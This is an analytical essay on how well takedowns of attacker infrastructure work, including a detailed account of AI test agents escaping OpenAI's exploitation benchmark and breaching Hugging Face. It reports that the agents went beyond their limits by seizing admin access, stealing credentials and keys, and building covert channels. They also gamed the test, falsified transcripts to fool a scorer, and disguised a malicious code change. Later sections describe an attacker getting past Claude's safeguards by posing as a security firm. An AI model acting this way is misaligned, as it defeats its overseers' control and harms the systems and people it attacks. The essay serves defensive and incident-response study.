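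Nadji and colleagues checked three Microsoft takedowns by counting lookups at a large North American internet provider over the 14 days around each one. The 2011 action against Kelihos missed almost none of the domains linked to known malware. Microsoft missed far more in the 2012 action against 3322.org, a service that hosted many malicious domains. Domains linked to malware received 14 times as many lookups as the ones Microsoft had redirected to its sinkhole. Microsoft had also taken over the service's name servers, so the malicious domains it missed had more reliable service than before.

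Removing everything on shared servers would catch more of the attacker's domains but also more legitimate ones. For 3322.org, it could have disrupted up to 20.9 million extra lookups a day, compared with 574,000 if defenders had removed only domains with a bad reputation. Nadji and colleagues call the broader choice the "nuclear" option and leave the decision to people.

They also ran rza on 45 botnets active in April 2013. It found no fallback in 25 and a fixed list of spare domains in 17, so they concluded that removing domains would probably disable 42 of the 45. Nobody tested this by taking the botnets down. Edwards objects that two weeks is too short to detect a recovery, and that DNS records may not show an attacker returning by another route. The Kelihos takedown supports his objection, because it looked successful in the lookup data, but the malware had a peer-to-peer fallback and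 new variants soon appeared.

### What accompanied larger effects

Removing infrastructure alone has typically reduced attacks for a few weeks at most. The two largest lasting drops in Edwards's data, after Bredolab and Rustock, followed the physical seizure of servers. But Spamit.com, a business that paid spammers, had closed just before the Bredolab takedown, and spam rates worldwide began a steady decline around December 2010, perhaps because email filters had improved. With these other changes happening around the same time, the two cases can't establish that seizures work better.

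The 2025 action against Lumma, another password stealer, is consistent with that idea. Police failed to seize its central server, and SC Media's *Lumma infostealer recovers from global clampdown* reports that the security company Trend Micro saw Lumma's infrastructure growing again within weeks.

Pressure on payment processing may have reduced spam more than any of the botnet takedowns did. In 2011, researchers identified a handful of banks that processed most payments for goods advertised in spam. Visa tightened its rules for merchants soon afterwards, and seven months later spammers were complaining that they couldn't find reliable card processing. Edwards's model shows another decline in spam from June 2012. A bank willing to process these payments is much harder to replace than a server, but the timing doesn't prove that Visa's rules caused the decline.

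Changing how customers see the risk has also had longer-lasting effects than removing websites. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. For six months, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise, which makes a worldwide cause less likely. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

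Around the December 2022 seizures, the NCA also ran fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded within about a week of its peak. On Hack Forums, a site popular with less skilled hackers, Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest and less confidence that booters were legal. Five years earlier, posters had mostly dismissed British police as incapable.

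At least some operators took the risk seriously too. Of the 23 whose booters never returned after December, two tried to sell their websites or find freelance work, and the rest left quietly. Those who remained were probably more committed, which may explain why all the booters seized in May came back.

### Which results depend on people

None of these studies measured AI-run infrastructure, so applying their results to it requires some guesswork. Booter operators spent much of the time before their return waiting or deciding, which an AI agent with standing instructions could skip. Agents also don't fear arrest or get bored, though the people who deploy them might. Government hackers working from their own country, however, have little reason to fear arrest.

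Takedowns should also drive customers away from AI-run services that sell to the public, no matter how quickly an agent rebuilds them. They would not have this effect on an attacker who uses the infrastructure only for his own break-ins, because he has no customers.

Automation can also make an attacker slower to react to a takedown. Months after the December seizures, one customer's software was still sending hundreds of attack requests a day to a booter domain that police controlled, probably because nobody had checked whether the attacks were working. An AI agent that checked the results of its attacks would detect that they were failing.

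Searching DNS records for related domains should still work when an agent registers the domains, provided it reuses servers. Testing malware for fallback plans is less likely to work, because an agent could wait until it loses one route before choosing another, which would leave nothing in the malware for defenders to find in advance. Agents still need to pay for servers, so pressure on payments could remain effective unless the agents use stolen accounts.

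Measurements would also have to be more frequent. Edwards and Vu and colleagues modelled weekly figures, and Ife and colleagues observed only one day in seven. If an agent restored a control server within 15 minutes, none of these methods would reliably detect the interruption. To tell whether a takedown had failed or had worked only briefly, researchers would need minute-by-minute records of activity from the attacked network or the hosting company.

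## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Records of this kind exist for one attack run by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies later published detailed timelines, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning. Until 20 July, neither company knew that both were dealing with the same agents, and each tried to stop them in its own way.

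According to OpenAI's technical report, the test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack software using a particular flaw. The company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat and concluded that Hugging Face held useful material.

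*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The three investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

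### How Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Activity peaked at 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, according to daily counts that noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* takes from that reconstruction. The agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's machines that day. According to OpenAI, they went from one machine to administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours.

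Hugging Face says the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could also have found them. The agents tried more routes than a human would have, and most of them failed, which hid the successful one among thousands of failures. SANS, a security training organisation, says many of the early probes looked too minor individually to escalate. It recommends planting fake credentials and decoy systems, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones and any use of them is a clear sign of an attack.

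Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to triage alerts, connected enough of these weak signals to flag the intrusion. But TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a blog post based on the published timeline, reports that the software then failed to alert the on-call team. If so, AI made detection faster, but the company still lost time over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

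The agents worked from short-lived sandboxes that started empty, so in each new one they had to reinstall their tools and reconnect to their C2 channels. These channels ran through ordinary public web services. For a time, compromised machines checked a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site every five seconds for new instructions. The agents also took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, and used it as their base outside OpenAI.

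The agents switched C2 channels when something blocked them, as the word "self-migrating" in Hugging Face's first disclosure suggested. But much of their rebuilding was routine, because a temporary sandbox disappears whether or not defenders have noticed it. They also lost little when a sandbox disappeared, because they kept credentials, tools and notes on a shared message board inside OpenAI's network and could resume work from a new sandbox. In FlipIt, wiping a machine forces the attacker to repeat the effort of getting back in, but these agents had stored most of what they needed for that elsewhere.

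On Monday 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems and asked Modal to lock them out of the sandbox. In the process, it recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox, which the reconstruction of the attack depends on. If Modal had deleted the sandbox after an abuse report, these logs might have been lost.

Hugging Face then fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Rebuilding the machines alone wouldn't have been enough, because the agents had collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories, the staff messaging system and the company's virtual private network (VPN). They had already used the VPN credentials to connect the Modal sandbox to the internal network. Any credential that Hugging Face missed could have let them back into a rebuilt system.

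The damage to customers was limited. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking tests, stored in five datasets. It also found that the agents had read some operational records of searches but had not altered any public models or software packages.

### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face still had to work out what the agents had done and which credentials they had taken. Reading thousands of actions by hand was impractical, so the company used AI agents to analyse the log. Its staff first tried leading hosted models, but the work involved sending large amounts of real attack commands, malicious code and C2 data, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters couldn't distinguish responders from criminals, because a responder asking what a piece of malware does may send almost the same text as a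 criminal trying to improve it.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The model helped rebuild the timeline, decode most of the data the agents had disguised, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

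Wijk and colleagues met the same obstacle while working on OpenAI's premises. Filters on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access, which they call crucial. A provider can therefore solve the problem for investigators it knows, and access programmes for defenders try to do this on a larger scale. But applying for an exception during an attack takes time. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model that can run locally before an incident, and SANS likewise argues that only a tested model counts as a fallback. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns defenders not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material.

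Defenders also need to check what the model reports. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. One of their analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the model did not make clear that this was malicious.

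GLM-5.2 is a different model, but the material it analysed was at least as confusing. SANS describes a log full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled rootkits, malware that hides deep inside a system. But Hugging Face compared the agents' logs with its own platform's records, which probably caught some mistakes.

The METR and Redwood investigation used roughly $400,000 of AI credits in six days, which OpenAI provided for free. METR and Redwood had far more text to analyze than Hugging Face did, so a smaller incident should cost much less, but few victims could afford close to $400,000.

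### What OpenAI did between 27 June and 29 July

OpenAI's agents had been misusing one of the company's internal servers since the spring. The server ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, and supplied software packages to test machines that had no direct internet connection. Agents began leaving each other messages on it in May. On 26 June they gained administrator access and created their own accounts.

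A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and identified both the message board and the agents' use of the server to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test run didn't need to stop. The response failed at this decision, after the staff had detected the activity and identified its cause. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.

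The agents lost their access only because they used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken full control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders found the suspicious activity. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

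Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. By that afternoon they had set up a new message board on the rebuilt server, using a method that the repairs hadn't blocked. The rebuild had erased the old messages, so the agents couldn't have been following notes left there. OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board was in use, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board. If so, rebuilding the server couldn't remove everything that helped them recreate the channel, because some of it was in the model.

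On 13 July, agents stole the key that the server used to sign administrator passes, and OpenAI didn't notice. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material and code for using it, which the first group had left in a part of the server's storage that they could read without logging in. They used these files to make a new administrator pass. They didn't need to hide a program on the server, because they could make another pass whenever they needed to regain access.

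The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took control of the machine that ran the server and created another administrator account. Responders deleted that account eight hours later.

In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six pods (groups of programs that run together) that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. During the day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the test machines' outbound connections. It later removed the package server from that research environment.

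Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, teams had reported stopping all work that used the research model's family, and OpenAI had locked away the model files. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been in light use. Although OpenAI owned the models and the machines they ran on, it took ten days from the 19 July alert to find and stop the last version.

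### How matching credentials connected the two investigations

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know who had attacked it or which model they had used. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators examined files that agents had stored in an account at an outside company, which the technical report calls Organization 1. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the July attack. According to the technical report, two of the credentials matched. Hugging Face had also come across the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

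Credentials were particularly good evidence because each is unique and both companies could check them. Earlier clues were harder to interpret. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server, but that could equally have meant that somebody had hacked OpenAI or that an OpenAI employee was running a script.

Hugging Face had locked the agents out a week before the companies made the connection. On 19 July, near the end of that week, agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems. A way to check stolen credentials against other companies' investigations might have alerted OpenAI sooner. Companies would have needed to compare the credentials without revealing them, because many would still have worked.

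Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". According to the article, it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

### Which steps removed the operator

The operator in this case consisted of the running agents and the models and computing power they ran on. The defenders' steps removed different parts of the attack.

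| Date | Step | What it removed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds its package server | Server, accounts and stored messages | Agents regain internet access and a message board on 8 July, after tests resume |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at once, for an unknown reason | Part of the operator, including the main coordinators | The remaining agents continue, but are less active |
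| 13 July | Hugging Face revokes credentials and has Modal lock the agents out | Stolen access and the agents' outside base | Agents lose access to Hugging Face; attacks inside OpenAI continue |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stops the tests, then removes pods, repositories and accounts | The running agents, then their infrastructure | OpenAI reports no further attacks |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related versions | The models needed to start new agents | OpenAI reports no further attacks |

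The two clean-ups at OpenAI differed mainly in what happened to the agents operating the infrastructure. After the first, OpenAI restarted the same kind of test with the same models, and new agents soon found another way out. During the second, responders began stopping the agents before removing the infrastructure, so far fewer agents were left to rebuild it. OpenAI then kept the test and the models switched off. Because it did all of this within a few days, we can't tell from this case whether the second clean-up would have lasted if the agents had kept running.

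At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some external process shut them down, but don't know what it was. The shutdown was an unplanned test of partial removal. Messages about Hugging Face fell sharply, so the attack was already losing strength before Hugging Face contained it.

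The remaining agents continued the intrusion after losing the coordinators. Hugging Face reconstructed nearly 3,900 actions on 12 July, and the agents connected an outside machine to its VPN late that evening and copied source code early the next morning. The message board was still there, so they could still use credentials and methods that the stopped agents had posted. Removing an attacker's leading agents may therefore achieve less than defenders expect if the agents' shared records stay in place.

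Revoking credentials stopped the remaining agents from using Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues quote three agents that discovered they had lost access. One considered getting a new token but decided to wait. Another concluded that a service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. The third told the others that the credential no longer worked. None of them had a backup way in. This is consistent with stolen access being harder to replace than a server, although three agents are a very small sample. By then the agents also had less reason to return, because they hadn't found what they wanted to know about the test in Hugging Face's systems.

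### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents completely isolated from each other, but they divided up the work, gave each other assignments and agreed on signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

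The agents could also hand work to a successor. The agent that had started the main board sent its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, the newer agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. TrendAI argued that a few text files could make a human botnet operator replaceable, and here one agent used another's notes to replace it. However, the investigators caution that coordination sometimes broke down and that their AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

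OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think their main aim was to learn how the test scored answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the data that counted as a correct answer, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any agent that had cheated. OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anybody. The motive matters to responders because it affects what agents look for next. Agents that only wanted solutions might have stopped once they had copied the relevant datasets.

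Fear of failing this imaginary check also led agents to falsify records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined, contained false entries for commands or their results. All the examples found were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Still, an investigator who relies on a log from a machine the attacker controlled should compare it with records from elsewhere.

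OpenAI had considerable control over the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It could also remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They praise OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming and for inviting them back twice to see more data. They took no payment beyond the free credits. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report nonetheless called the terms of access extremely restrictive and suggested that laws should require outside investigations of serious incidents.

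The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies, so no independent investigator has reported on why staff let the run continue on 27 June. The blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) criticised OpenAI's own report for lacking self-reflection about the company's decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

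### The 30-minute pause rule

OpenAI has since introduced a time limit for deciding whether to stop a suspicious run. It is extending software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions across its training and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages responders at any hour. If they can't conclusively show that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

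Under this rule, responders who are unsure about an activity must pause it, whereas an ordinary procedure lets it continue until somebody finds a good enough reason to stop it. If both time limits had applied on 19 July and staff had met them, they would have paused the activity within about an hour, and the agents did not read the 956 secrets until more than two and a half hours after the alert.

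It is less clear whether the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders that day knew the activity came from a hacking test, and they could easily have dismissed an alert about hacking during such a test as false. The rule will help in a case like that only if staff treat an agent that leaves its assigned environment as a real incident, even when they know which test it came from. OpenAI is developing criteria for this and clearer rules about who may pause or restart an activity.

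A pause also depends on someone answering the page, so OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It is also building tools to find and stop every run of a particular test or type of agent across the company.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and agents in a future incident might behave differently.

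Pausing a test because of a false alert also does relatively little harm, since OpenAI loses only some time and computing power. By contrast, a hospital that switched off its patient records after 30 minutes of doubt could harm people. Other organisations could copy the rule most easily for their own AI agents and for systems they can interrupt without serious harm.

### Other escapes from tests

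OpenAI's agents had also got out of a test or training environment on 26 May 2026, before the July intrusion. During unrelated research, they reached the internet and used credentials they had found online to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. A team at OpenAI noticed around then that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but nearly six weeks later the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise the significance of the agents' communication. As evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, Wijk and colleagues link to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about agents' unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests. In both of OpenAI's escapes, staff saw early signs while the agents were still active but didn't act on them until much later.

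### How far the case applies to hostile attackers

OpenAI wanted to stop the agents and could do so because it owned the models, ran the tests and controlled the computers. A criminal group running an open-weight model would not want to stop its agents, and its victims might never identify it. The victims would have to rely on steps like those Hugging Face took on 13 July, such as revoking credentials and getting a cloud company to shut down the attacker's infrastructure. Those steps worked against agents that had no strong reason to return, but an attacker who wanted money or a particular secret might have tried again with another stolen credential.

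The agents also had resources that few criminals could match. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and no one outside the company had access to the research model. When OpenAI tested the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, they were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems. That makes ordinary use less worrying, but a criminal could write different instructions. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of agents like these and to use them more effectively.

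The companies wrote the main accounts themselves, and both had reputations to protect. Hugging Face could reconstruct only the actions in the logs it recovered, so the total number of actions may have been higher than 17,600. But the accounts support each other on the central points. The credentials matched, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read confirm that agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July. There is much less evidence about the decisions inside OpenAI, including the one to let the test run continue on 27 June, because the company's own report is the main source.

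## Field reports of AI agents used by criminals and states

Criminals and governments have deliberately used AI agents in attacks, unlike OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Security companies and government agencies have described several such deliberate attacks since November 2025. In nearly all of them, AI made the break-in faster. In some, agents also prepared ways to get back in, or ran the attack from a victim's own computers. There is much less evidence that agents replaced infrastructure after defenders removed it. Most of that evidence concerns agents that moved to new internet addresses when a target blocked the old ones.

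### The campaign Anthropic stopped in 2025

Anthropic attributes the spying campaign it disclosed in November 2025 to GTG-1002, which it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in some cases. The group got around the safeguards on Anthropic's model, Claude, by posing as a security firm testing defences.

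The operators chose the targets. Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote the attack code. It needed an operator's approval to attack, to use stolen credentials on particular systems, and to copy data out. Anthropic estimated that people spent at most 20 minutes on key phases in which Claude worked for several hours. It also estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the work, but people still made most of the important decisions. Claude sometimes made up results, and Anthropic thought this made a fully autonomous attack unlikely for now.

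Claude sped up the break-ins and also created backdoor accounts on victims' systems, which gave the group a way to regain access. The summary doesn't mention Claude replacing any server or domain. But Claude wrote reports on its work throughout the campaign, which let a different operator take over or resume after an interruption. Like the notes in TrendAI's logs, such reports could help a group rebuild after a takedown.

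### What attackers asked AI to do

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, described how AI made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware. By May 2026, Google was reporting that AI coding had also sped up attackers' development of "infrastructure suites". Better setup tools probably make it faster to rebuild after a takedown, but an attacker who writes such tools with AI may still run them by hand.

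AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor keep logs of prompts on the user's computer. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected many of these logs from attackers' machines, and they show what the attackers asked for. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes three main uses, which mostly speed up familiar work: writing malicious software, running criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and looking for vulnerabilities, sometimes to claim a reward for reporting them.

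Skilled attackers built sophisticated tools with AI, while novices got programs that technically worked but could do little to update or improve them. This weakens TrendAI's argument that a few text files can make a botnet operator replaceable, since a novice who can't improve a tool will also struggle when a takedown breaks it. However, the logs came from attackers careless enough to leave them where researchers could find them, and more careful attackers may get more out of the same models.

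Google's September 2026 report includes a case in which AI helped build the operation as well as run it. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up a group of attacking agents there. Using an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and some instruction files, the criminal planned, built and ran a mass credential theft in under six hours. The victim or its cloud provider could have shut this base down, but an abuse report would probably not have arrived before the campaign ended.

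### A ransomware attack with five ways back in

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes a ransomware case that the security company investigated. A human attacker set the goals and made the important decisions, while AI agents did the technical work. The agents got in through a public interface, searched the victim's code for passwords, and used what they found to take over the system that stored the victim's administrator credentials. The intrusion took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks.

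The agents also set up five kinds of recovery channel: login keys, cloud identities, small cloud programs that run on demand, settings that restart a program after it is stopped, and the automated system that builds the company's software. If responders miss any one of these, the attacker could get back in. Unit 42 warns that agents make it easier for an attacker to maintain and test this many channels at once, and recommends revoking credentials, freezing build systems and isolating cloud accounts all at the same time. It doesn't report whether the agents ever used a channel to return after losing access.

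The attackers tried to plant another backdoor in the files that define the company's cloud setup, but the company's code repository blocked the change. Ordinary access controls can therefore stop attackers from creating a way back in that responders would otherwise have to find.

Some of Unit 42's information about the AI came from the attacker, who described the models and agents during the ransom negotiations and had a motive to sound formidable. But investigators also found parallel calls to several AI models, as well as files that agents had used to pass information to each other. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise reports that agents in other campaigns used standard tools but left distinctive traces.

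### Google's report of an unattended attack

A system that Google calls exploit_agent carried out the unattended attack that Google reported on 16 November 2026. According to Otto, its targets included French media, entertainment and education websites, and Russian-language comments in the code led Google to attribute it to Russian speakers. Investigators also found scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs on a hacked web server that let an attacker send it commands. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. Otto also mentions a staging server that held victims' data but doesn't say who set it up.

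Even if exploit_agent can't replace a lost server, it could make takedowns less effective. Each new security fix reveals another flaw it can attack, so an attacker who loses a set of compromised machines could use the next fix to find more. Replacing them is easier if the program can keep breaking in without supervision.

Google also found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave a lot of evidence. Many AI-written attacks don't work. The developers of PHP, a programming language many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

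### Government reports from Switzerland, Italy and Britain

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded. Three of the targets were operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. The attackers got into two of these three without causing major disruption. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or their tools.

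The Swiss agency says agents switch methods when defences respond. That makes the attacks adaptive as defined here, but an agent can change how it breaks in without needing a new server. Italy's national response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours and adjust their actions within seconds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which gave the attacker a foothold for further work by agents. These are strong accounts of speed, but none describes an agent rebuilding infrastructure after a takedown.

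### ARTEX

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its systems to find weaknesses. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in late July 2026. It works with any AI model, and its agents can carry out a whole test, from reconnaissance to copying data out, with little human involvement. The operator installs it on a server and controls it through a web console. The agents attack from outside, so defenders won't find ARTEX on a victim's machine.

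On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked ARTEX to data thefts from South Korean financial institutions. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dated the breaches to late September and early October. The attacker got into a loan service for brokers at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.

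Researchers found this operation partly because the attacker had left folders of prompts and session records open to the public, even though the attacker's agents could have moved the operation at any time. Censys, a company that scans the internet, later found that the folders had been open in mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report.

*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) describes a second case, two campaigns by Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state. In the four days to 14 October, the group tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations without success, and Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins. The next day, the group used the same infrastructure to attack customers of ConnectWise, whose cloud backup service had privileged access to their Microsoft 365 systems. The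 attack reached the systems of more than 2,250 organisations, but Microsoft didn't say how many the group compromised.

Storm-0940 did not need to rebuild anything between the two campaigns, because the infrastructure behind the failed logins still worked. ConnectWise then shut down the backup service on 17 October, which cut off that route into every customer at once but left customers without the service for days. Before the shutdown, ARTEX's agents had changed application credentials in some customers' systems so that the group could return. Each affected customer still had to find and remove those credentials after the service went offline. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) treats this abuse of credentials as central to the attack.

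### What happened after ARTEX left GitHub

The day after CrowdStrike's report, the developer Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub and said it would no longer be open source. Autumn-27 added that ARTEX was meant for authorised tests.

The removal stopped official distribution but did not affect copies people had already downloaded. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and by 24 November users had copied it more than 6,900 times. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX consoles were visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, a count it links to the security company Intezer. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

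The removal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but it may not have caused the growth either. The other 831 consoles appeared before the removal. Fewer than 10 a week appeared in August, so most of the 831 must have appeared in September and early October, which means use was already growing quickly. CrowdStrike had also made the program famous one day before the removal, so the effects of the removal and the publicity can't be separated.

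The researchers identified consoles by their favicon, the small icon a browser shows for a website, which is the same in every version, including renamed ones. They counted IP addresses, so a console that moved to a new address was counted twice. If an operator moved one console every eight days, it would have been counted about six times between the removal and the end of the count. The count missed consoles that their owners had hidden from the internet. The total could therefore be higher or lower than the number of copies running.

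The count of 8,427 consoles is an even less reliable measure of the number of attackers, because many consoles belonged to researchers and professional testers. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports a separate count by Censys, which found 1,465 exposed consoles by early November. About 650 of these were in two groups of identically configured machines, which left roughly 815 distinct installations. Only 155 of the 1,465 machines were also running another tool that attackers commonly use, though this doesn't prove that the other operators were harmless.

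The median console stayed reachable for eight days. Operators may have moved after somebody blocked them, but some had probably just tried the program and switched it off. At least some operators evidently had little need to move, since 1,458 consoles stayed up for at least 30 days. That number is too low, because roughly half of all the consoles first appeared after 25 October, too late to reach 30 days by the end of the count.

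The most direct evidence that ARTEX replaces infrastructure comes from the security company ReversingLabs, which analysed 184 operators' versions of the program. According to The Hacker News, it found that the agents replaced blocked IP addresses within minutes. But attackers could already do this without AI, and the finding doesn't show that the agents could replace a seized console, a closed AI account or a revoked password.

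Defenders can still recognise behaviour that stays the same across addresses, such as login attempts exactly one second apart. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives more detailed guidance on defending against such programs.

### Closing an attacker's AI account

Agents need a model to work, so the AI provider can stop them on all of an attacker's servers by cutting off access to it. The provider is also well placed to detect the attack because it processes both the attacker's instructions and the results the attacker's tools return. Anthropic could see the same accounts working against all of GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets, each of which could see only the activity on its own systems.

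Detecting misuse is still difficult because authorised testers send similar requests. Talos found that models' safeguards rarely stopped attackers, who usually claimed to have permission. In one case, a model objected to a request from someone running denial-of-service attacks, but only after the person had built the tools. A provider therefore has to look for suspicious patterns across many requests and act on the account. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to GTG-1002, improved its detection and notified the authorities and industry partners. Google says it also disables attackers' accounts and cloud projects.

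Banning an account stops every agent running on it, including those halfway through a break-in. It can also weaken malware on machines that defenders haven't found. In November 2025, Google reported the first malware families that use a language model to write code while they are running. If all copies use the same access key, blocking that key cuts them all off from the model.

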